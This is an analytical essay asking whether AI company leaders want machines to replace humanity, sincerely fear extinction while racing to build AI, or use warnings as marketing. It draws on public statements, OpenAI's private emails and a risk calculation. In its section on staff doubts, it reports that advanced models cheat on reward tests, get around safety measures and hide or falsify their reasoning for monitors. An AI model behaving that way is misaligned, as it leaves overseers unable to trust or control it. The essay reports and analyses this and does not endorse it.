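Even if Torres is right about all of this and posthumans would certainly let us die out, it doesn't follow that the people working towards posthumans want us to die out. A couple might put their savings into a friend's restaurant that their accountant correctly predicts will close within a year. They want a restaurant and don't want to go bankrupt, even though their plan will bankrupt them.

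As with the couple, the answer for AI leaders depends on what they believe. If they expect posthumans and humans to live side by side, they are making a mistake that might kill everyone, which is a very serious thing to accuse them of. If they privately agree with Torres and carry on, they are like Omar, the invented laboratory head who accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits, except that the outcome they accept is closer to certain. Torres's wider charge is true as a claim about what they want only if they agree with Torres and are pleased, or at least count our disappearance among their aims.

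Torres replies that the coexistence view is too implausible to protect us, however many people profess it. This is a fair warning, because a sincere belief in coexistence won't keep anyone alive if the belief is false. But the view's implausibility is weak evidence about motives, since people often sincerely believe implausible things, especially when their careers depend on it.

Torres also remarks that Dario Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. That may be so, but an executive who hated the idea wouldn't say it either, so his silence doesn't show which view he holds. It is more useful to ask any leader who looks forward to posthumans what should happen to people who refuse to become posthuman. Would they keep their land, or a vote? Would anything stop posthumans from changing their minds later? A leader with detailed answers would seem much more likely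 to believe in coexistence than one who had never thought about it.

Several leaders have a favourite picture of such a future, though it comes from fiction. Stewartson (2026), in *Elon's Endgame*, lists Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis, Amodei and Musk among those who have recommended Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation of humans and AIs. Stewartson's newsletter is hostile to Musk, and he thinks Musk has modelled himself on one of Banks's villains. Recommending a novel doesn't commit anyone to its politics. But if these men do see the Culture as an ideal, they favour a future in which humans flourish under the care of much cleverer machines. Anyone who thinks humans should govern themselves has reason to dislike that future, but it doesn't involve human extinction.

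### Sam Altman and merging

Torres doesn't think Altman is a successionist. The case against him is that he wants to become a posthuman and is building the technology that would make this possible.

The most concrete evidence is from 2018, when Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve customers' brains so someone could later digitise them. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told *MIT Technology Review*, according to Truthdig. He expected this to become possible within his lifetime, and signed up in case he died first.

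Altman's remark to the magazine is only a prediction, but his choice to sign up to have his brain digitised shows that he wanted this future for himself. It also shows that he wanted to go on existing, which is a very ordinary wish and rather different from Sutton's willingness to see humans disappear if they held the universe back. Signing up is almost no evidence of what Altman wants for other people, since he could hope to live as software and be happy for them to stay as they are.

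Altman's argument about merging is more troubling. According to Torres, Altman holds that "we" will "survive" the arrival of superintelligence only if we "merge" with machines. This is both a forecast and a recommendation. Its wording counts against the idea that he wants us gone, since someone happy to see humanity replaced wouldn't need to look for a way for "us" to survive.

But if merging is the only way to survive, people who don't merge won't survive. That is very close to the premise Torres's argument otherwise lacks. Critics have to guess whether most leaders think ordinary humans could live alongside superintelligence. According to Torres, Altman, whose company is trying to build it, has said they couldn't.

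A lot then depends on whom Altman means by "we". He may imagine that everyone will be able to merge and that nearly everyone will choose to, as nearly everyone took up the mobile phone. He would then expect *Homo sapiens* to end through a very large number of individual choices, without anyone having to die. Many people would hate that strange future, but it is very different from a massacre. People who refused would still be in trouble. If Altman believes that, he is helping to create a world in which they must change into something else or perish, and he hasn't asked them.

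He may no longer believe it. In 2025 he predicted that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who merge with machines can survive. The evidence shows that Altman is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits, at least in his own life. It doesn't show that he wants the rest of us to disappear, or how much he would give up to protect people who want to remain human.

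### Elon Musk and the bootloader

Musk is harder to judge because he has talked about the subject for more than a decade, and almost every theory fits something he has said. His remarks about humanity as a "biological bootloader" have changed the most. In each of them, he may be predicting that machines will surpass us, accepting this with resignation, or approving of it.

Musk at first feared superintelligence. According to Ginevra Davis in Arena, he told Hassabis in 2012 that colonies on Mars would keep humanity going if a catastrophe struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there, and Musk had no answer. On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "unfortunately" becoming more probable. He was making a prediction, and the words "hope"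 and "unfortunately" show that he disliked the outcome he predicted.

Musk's other remarks from those years are consistent with this. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI endangered civilisation in a way that car accidents and faulty drugs did not.

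Like Altman, Musk came to see merging with machines as the solution. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports him saying that humans must merge to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. In an undated remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he called merging the best case and said that "we are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively". He was describing how people who use Google and social networks are programming a collective AI with their questions and answers. In that context the phrase describes something already happening, and he didn't say whether he minded.

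#### From warning to "game on"

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. That July, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described Musk and Altman as competing to create a superintelligence that would save humanity from extinction. Musk kept warning about AI as his company grew. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad".

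On 2 April 2025 he used the image again: "As I mentioned several years ago, it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological ..." This time he did not express hope or write "unfortunately". Davis reads this as coming from a man who had given up after trying for over ten years to find a good ending for humanity, though she also senses some awe in it.

Her reading may be right, but two missing words are weak evidence for it. Musk presented the post as a repetition of what he had said before, so he may have seen no need to repeat his regret. Taken alone, the 2025 post is a prediction he could have made whether he feared the outcome or welcomed it.

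In July 2025 Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. PC Gamer quotes him saying of his earlier resistance to AI that he had been "living in denial. Now it is game on." He had resigned himself to being unable to prevent what he feared, and had started to enjoy it.

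#### The bootloader as a success

In 2026 Musk began to describe a future of mostly machine intelligence as something to aim for. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that at Davos in January he was still presenting his companies as a way to protect humans, who might be the only intelligent life in the universe. In an interview that Gizmodo covered, he said he expected humans to be "a very tiny percentage of all intelligence" and that it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. People don't normally say "ideally" about things they consider essential, but Musk was stumbling through the sentence as he spoke, so the word is weak evidence of his motives.

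The clearest change came in early October. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk now thought serving as a bootloader could count as success for humanity, if it meant spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth. The essayist Jack Despain Zhou took him to mean that this would be a good fate for us, and recalls in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) thinking "I don't want this".

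In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just a bootloader, but twelve years later he described circumstances in which he would be pleased if they were. In the later post he approves of humans doing that job, but he doesn't say what happens to them once it is done. Davis notes that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up.

The circumstances also give some reason not to treat the post as a carefully considered statement of Musk's beliefs. His companies were interested in running AI in orbit, so talk of superintelligence among the stars was close to a sales pitch. He was also posting a lot that weekend. Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that on 4 October Musk announced he would stop saying "AI" and say "SI", the president's preferred term, and agreed to rename a company accordingly. Earlier in the year, thezvi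 had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk was "more confused than ever" about how to make AI turn out well, and that confusion could lead him to contradict himself even if he was hiding nothing.

Later that month Musk told Isaacson that the threat to humanity's existence was still real and that he had never denied it. He said that nobody could stop the race alone, and that he would rather take part than watch because a participant might be able to steer it. He also doubted that humans could keep control of machines a million times smarter than themselves. He was predicting what would happen and resigning himself to it, and he gave no sign that he would be glad to see humans go.

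An interviewer finally put the matter to him directly. On 1 December *Tablet* magazine released the first episode of its podcast *God Coded*, in which the host asked Musk whether humanity's being a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. In the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a different article from the one on the Isaacson conversation, Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed ours millions of times over, but that he didn't think humans should therefore leave the stage. He named Banks's Culture as the future he liked best, because its machines are friendly guardians that help humans to thrive. He also attacked people who think the world would be better with nobody in it, and suggested that they start with themselves. (The headlines went to another remark. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) quotes him saying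 of Tesla's humanoid robot, "To Optimus, we are the gods".)

This was his fullest answer, and it addressed this question directly, so it should count for more than a post or a passing "ideally". Judging by his own words, Musk expects machines to take control, has largely accepted that, and sometimes finds it glorious, though he still says he wants humans to be there.

One of Musk's reasons for keeping humans, though, would not reassure Torres. Musk told *Tablet* that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans cope well with conditions on Earth and could serve as a last line of safety. In an earlier interview he had likewise worried that AI might be "brittle" and called biological intelligence a "backstop". This reason would disappear if machines became tough enough to look after themselves, and humans would then have to rely on the machines liking them.

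## The case that leaders fear extinction and build anyway

Musk's history also fits a different explanation, which is that he was frightened of AI, decided nobody could stop it, and chose to build it himself rather than leave it to people he trusted less. Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Amodei have all spoken of the danger for years while building the technology. If they mean what they say, a company can put everyone at risk even though nobody in charge of it wants anyone to die.

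### Warnings from before the products

Legg's warnings are the earliest. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, the website LessWrong asked him how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, with technology playing a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to ControlAI's collection. He also called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. DeepMind had nothing to sell at the time, and Legg told TIME that a lot of people found such talk "completely bonkers". He still raised the risk with job applicants, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

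Altman published his essay *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. He said that a superintelligence could wipe us out without caring about us either way, because it might need our resources for some goal of its own. He then came close to Davis and Verdon's argument from evolution, writing that if humans stopped being the fittest species, their disappearance would in a sense be the system working as designed. But he also wrote, "I feel we should fight it."

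In a sequel, Altman asked governments to regulate superintelligence. He also imagined some happy endings, in which people upload themselves and live forever in computers, or the machine somehow becomes "a descendent of humanity". That last phrase sounds like Moravec, but Altman qualified it with "maybe" and didn't elaborate, so it counts for less than his plain statement that people should fight.

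Amodei, whom Altman thanked for reading drafts of both essays, said in July 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. He was working at OpenAI then, before Anthropic existed. There is less early evidence of Hassabis's views. In 2014, the year he sold DeepMind to Google, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported that he planned a board to consider the dangers of AI. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

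These dates count against the theory that the warnings are marketing, because the people giving them had no product to sell at the time. But the dates don't rule it out. Musk's gift shows that by 2015 a rich man would pay people to work on this danger, so a founder who wanted his money had a reason to share his fears. Altman asked Musk for help with a new laboratory three months after publishing his essay.

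When Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the joint statement on extinction in May 2023, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT and all three had something to gain from attention. The statement is more believable because it matches what they had said when they had less to gain. But it is a single sentence, with no estimate of how large the risk is and no commitment to slow down.

They have continued to warn of the danger since then. Altman sounded calmer in 2025, but when an interviewer asked that October whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". Hassabis said in February 2025 that it seemed "insane" to think there was nothing to worry about. A year later he called for "robust guardrails" against losing control of AI, according to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril should we lose control*. Musk told Senator Ted Cruz in March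 2025 that there was a 20 per cent chance, or maybe 10, of killer robots annihilating humanity within five to ten years. In January 2026 Amodei said the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

### What they wrote in private

OpenAI's founders also exchanged private emails between 2015 and 2018. These became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charitable mission he had funded. Some are from court filings, and OpenAI (2024) published others to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order.

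On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would hold the technology on behalf of the world and support all regulation. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but in the same message he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

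Altman had something to gain from sounding worried, because he was writing to Musk, a billionaire who had been warning about AI in public. Musk's own emails are harder to explain that way, because he was one of OpenAI's main funders and so wasn't trying to win anyone's backing. In February 2016, during an exchange about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

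In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, and Greg Brockman, now its president, told Musk that their goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental task a human can.) They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might become such a dictator, and wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become one. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

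These men were plainly afraid, but much of their fear was of each other. A dictator with a superintelligence would be dreadful but might leave most people alive. Brockman was more direct about extinction in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He wrote this in a passage about keeping the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was thinking of its reputation as well as everyone's survival.

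The founders had also heard that they might be making things worse. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research could increase the risk to the world. The message linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compares the plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever addressed the concern, replying that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after he had forwarded the warning.

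None of the founders writes in these emails that machines should replace people. But lawyers chose many of the emails, and one reader of the archive suspects that people in such positions save their frankest talk for the phone. The omission is also weak evidence of what Altman or Brockman believed, because they were writing to Musk. He testified that OpenAI came about essentially because of the discussion in which Larry Page called him a speciesist, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), so anyone who secretly agreed with Page would have been unwise to tell him.

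### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Altman's email of May 2015 gives a reason for carrying on that people in the industry still use: someone will build this anyway, so it had better be us. Fortune (2026) quotes an insider, Marks, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how someone who fears extinction could reach this conclusion. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if a careful company builds superintelligence first, and 15 per cent if a careless one does. Assume there is no risk if nobody builds it, and let *q* be the chance that the careless company builds it if the careful one does not.

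- If the careful company builds, the risk is 10 per cent.
- If it abstains, the risk is *q* × 15 per cent.

When *q* is 90 per cent, abstaining leaves a risk of 13.5 per cent, so the careful company makes everyone safer by building. When *q* is 50 per cent, abstaining lowers the risk to 7.5 per cent. Abstaining is safer only when *q* is below 10/15, or two thirds. This threshold depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so it would be the same for risks of 1 and 1.5 per cent.

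One episode suggests that *q* can be high. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude in a dispute over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But replacing a leading laboratory in a race to superintelligence would be much harder than changing suppliers, and a careful company that dropped out might set progress back by years.

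The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI. If *q* is 60 per cent, abstaining lowers the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, but it also creates a 40 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the cures it might have found are lost. A person who cared enough about the cures would accept the extra percentage point of risk. But abstaining might only delay the technology, and researchers could use the delay to make it safer.

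The calculation also assumes that the careful company wins if it takes part. If it has only an even chance of beating the careless one, the risk of taking part is 12.5 per cent, halfway between 10 and 15. Abstaining is then safer whenever *q* is below five sixths.

Joining a race also speeds it up. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 scared Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival with Altman, according to Fortune (2026), and nine years later Musk founded xAI to compete with that rival. Hassabis has said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Suppose a careless company with no rival would take its time and run a 12 per cent risk, but the careful company's arrival makes everyone hurry and raises its own risk to 13 per cent. Building would then be more dangerous than staying out, even if *q*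 were 100 per cent.

Every company also thinks that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. DeepMind had Legg, who led its work on AI safety. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they didn't want Google to get there first. Sutskever and Brockman then didn't trust Musk with absolute control, and Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. For each company, *q* is close to 100 per cent partly because the others have done the same calculation. Three companies might all keep building even if each would gladly stop once the other two did.

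A rule that bound all of them would solve this problem, and a leader who sincerely feared extinction would probably want one. Amodei has asked for binding regulation. Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that countries seemed to be cooperating less.

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race early on. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 included a promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The draft suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements, and a company that wants to keep competing can usually find grounds to call a rival unsafe. OpenAI was still competing with all its rivals in late 2026.

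### Other reasons to build

Leaders may also build AI for reasons other than stopping someone worse, the most respectable being the good it might do. Hassabis founded DeepMind to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, a plan he discussed with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Legg told TIME that the world could become "a much, much better place". He saw a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as intended, and he gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the same year. Someone that hopeful can fear AI and still be impatient to build it. Altman was gloomier in 2015, when he wrote that superintelligence could solve many of humanity's problems but that this wasn't the default outcome.

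The best evidence about money as a motive comes from Brockman's private notes, which he presumably never expected anyone to read. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Later that year he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports both lines. OpenAI says that Musk chose snippets from the journal that read differently in context. The first line would probably sound self-interested in any context, but a man who hopes to become a billionaire also hopes to stay alive. A few months later he wrote that winning wouldn't matter if everyone died. Money seems to explain less about Altman in those years. He texted Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had.

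A desire for power fits the record of the negotiations better. Brockman testified that Musk had said "people needed to know he was in charge", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In the emails, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. People who want power have little to gain from machines that put themselves in charge, so they have reason both to fear losing control of AI and to want to build it themselves. Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage.

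A desire for fame is harder to document because few people write it down. Musk did tell OpenAI's first employees that "we have right on our side", and many people would enjoy being remembered for saving the world.

Sutskever's reports to Musk in 2017 are full of curiosity, and they suggest that he wasn't building AI only out of duty. In one he calls self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other, "magical", and describes simulated ants that have learned to wrestle. A month later he writes that with enough funding, OpenAI would have a real chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

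Believing that AI is inevitable makes all of these motives easier to act on. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, the only thing left to decide is who builds it, and most founders think it should be them.

A leader could have several of these motives and also want machines to succeed humanity. But the motives are common and explain well enough why a leader would build AI, so critics need other evidence to show that a leader wants succession.

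### Self-serving and sincere

Critics find it suspicious that leaders keep concluding they should do what will make them rich and powerful. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit, told lawyers that Musk, despite his fears, was building a company "in the exact same space", Jamaica Gleaner reports. The full headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* also mentions the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Fortune (2026) reports.

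The suspicion is reasonable. Nobody can measure *q* or either of the two risks, so a leader has to guess. One who badly wants to build will be tempted to think that rivals are unstoppable and that their own company is unusually careful. Both mistakes make building look safer than it is.

But people often believe things that suit them. Homeowners who object to a new block of flats usually do think it would spoil the street, as well as lower the price of their houses. Sutskever and Brockman described something similar in their email of September 2017, where they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years "drive our decisions". They hadn't challenged Musk's demand for control because their shares seemed good enough. Their concern about a dictatorship was sincere, but they had stopped thinking about it while things were going well for them, and they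 noticed this only the day before they wrote.

This explains what the leaders do but does little to excuse it, because a leader who has fooled himself about the danger can kill as many people as one who is lying about it. He still doesn't want them to die, and some of the companies' fiercest critics describe the companies in a way that fits that view. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* says that AI companies believe the benefits of superintelligence are "worth risking human extinction". People who believe that accept the risk, as Omar does, and would be relieved if someone removed it.

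### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many of the people who build these systems doubted the companies could release them safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The sources said such models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

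Mills describes two technical reasons for the alarm. Companies train their models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and as the models improve, they get better at cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on models writing out their reasoning so that a monitor can catch dangerous plans. The most advanced models show less of this reasoning, and according to the sources, some hide it completely or write a misleading version for the monitor. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than us "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

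The staff disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem. Others want the companies to keep their best models for internal use, or to stop training new ones.

The report complicates the claim that leaders are afraid. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Marks, however, had said in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both accounts could be accurate, since senior researchers aren't necessarily executives and the companies may differ. The staff's complaint is about greed and complacency, and an executive could be guilty of both and still be horrified by extinction.

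In public, the executives sound much like their worried employees. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). He later called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing the company had published in a while. He has also said, "I want people to have the agency over the future" (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026).

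OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was expensive. It had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

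## The case that warnings of extinction are marketing

Many critics think that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, and that the leaders exaggerate or invent their fear. Like the charge that leaders want machines to succeed humanity, this is a claim about motives and needs the same kind of evidence.

### What a warning can sell

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of extinction help sell AI. In his account, companies that want to be the most valuable in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," writes Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The journalist Brian Merchant had already made the same charge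 against OpenAI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him saying that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers. The podcaster Paris Marx thinks the main audience is investors and the press. The title of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets".

Fear of extinction could also lead governments to adopt rules that keep out competitors. Axios reports that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of inviting regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. A start-up can rent computer chips, but it would need expensive lawyers to show that it complied with safety rules. It is unclear how much this would help the big companies, because building a frontier model already costs more than almost any start-up can raise.

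A third benefit is distraction. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that people busy imagining extinction pay less attention to the damage AI is already doing. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

Some of these critics claim less than their headlines suggest. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Seymour doesn't doubt that the Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction in September 2026 believed what they said. Both men are describing the effect of the warnings, which could be the same whether or not anyone meant them. Only a stronger claim, that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, competes with the other explanations of why they build. If it is true, one would expect four things:

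- Leaders started to warn when they had something to sell.
- The people with the most money in AI warn the loudest.
- The warnings stop when they become expensive.
- In private, the same leaders don't sound worried.

### An older fear

David Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had worked in the field since long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that "these concerns go back decades", according to openparliament.ca. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke points to papers Eliezer Yudkowsky has published since at least 2008. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that, before OpenAI existed, they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

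All this shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be exploiting it. Legg, Altman and Amodei warned of extinction before they had products to sell, which is better evidence against the first prediction.

### Who warns and who doesn't

The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the second prediction in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all of them had done well since ChatGPT's release two years earlier. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction was good for the AI business, the heads of these companies should have been among its most eager promoters.

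He found that Musk was the only head of a Big Tech firm who said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company had perhaps gained more than any other, told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Some less senior executives did warn of extinction, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement on it.

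Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that such talk was bad for business. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

A defender of the marketing theory could reply that these companies sell different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large older businesses that frightened politicians could damage. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, and they need investors to believe that it will change everything. This version of the theory fits the facts better, but Huang is still hard to explain, since Nvidia would also profit if everyone thought AI was immensely powerful. It is also hard to explain why the leaders of Google DeepMind warn of extreme risks much more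 than the leaders of Google do, although the same shareholders own both.

Lovely has a simpler explanation. The founders of the AI companies had believed for years that AI would be hugely important, for good or ill, and went into the field for that reason. Nadella and Bezos were already running large businesses when AI became profitable.

### When warnings become expensive

Warnings became quieter as more money was at stake. Lovely notes that Altman told an interviewer in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay Altman published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction and named only one drawback, upheaval in the labour market. The next month, Amodei published 14,000 words on how wonderful the world could become with AI, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he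 listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but left out the threat he had once called the greatest of all.

These silences suggest that the leaders adjust what they say to suit their interests, but not that they thought talk of extinction was profitable. If it attracted investors, Altman had good reason to continue it while OpenAI was raising money, and if he wanted it to produce regulation, Congress was the obvious place for it. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators pushed the founders to sound calmer. He also notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta fought a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Companies that had been spreading fear to get regulated would probably have welcomed the bill, unless they wanted to write the rules themselves. Their opposition also makes it harder to believe that their leaders were very frightened.

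Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in 2026 was a harder test of the theory. In June the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its competitors worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that this came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially for the sale, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". The suggestion required Anthropic to give up very little until all its competitors agreed.

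Before selling shares, a company has to publish a prospectus that describes its business and its risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Its section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought that it played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

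The warning in Anthropic's prospectus was extreme for a share offering, though milder than the company's usual statements. Including it is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The mild wording is better evidence, because if Anthropic's leaders had thought that talk of extinction raised the value of their shares, they would presumably have emphasized it more in a document written for buyers, though cautious lawyers may have stopped them.

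Investors and analysts disagreed about whether such talk was good for the price. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answering "No" when asked if investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings helped. He argued that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers worried that the warnings would lead the White House to take a share of the company and leave them with less.

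In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised a record $81.3 billion, and that the price rose on the first day of trading. The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but we can't tell from the price whether they helped, because Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, to $16.8 billion, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy.

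### Behind closed doors

The theory's fourth prediction fits the evidence least well. OpenAI's founders were already writing to each other about the danger in emails they didn't expect the public to read. In about 2023, Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the major founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee, who had discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", replied that the concern was usually genuine.

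Jacob Coxon's remark that executives sound calmer in the press than in private also suggests that their fear is sincere. Someone faking fear to sell a product would sound more frightened in public than in private. Both accounts come from insiders, and a boss who kept up the act at work could have fooled them. But he would have had to keep it up for a very long time, sometimes in front of only one or two colleagues.

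### Gaffe or fear marketing?

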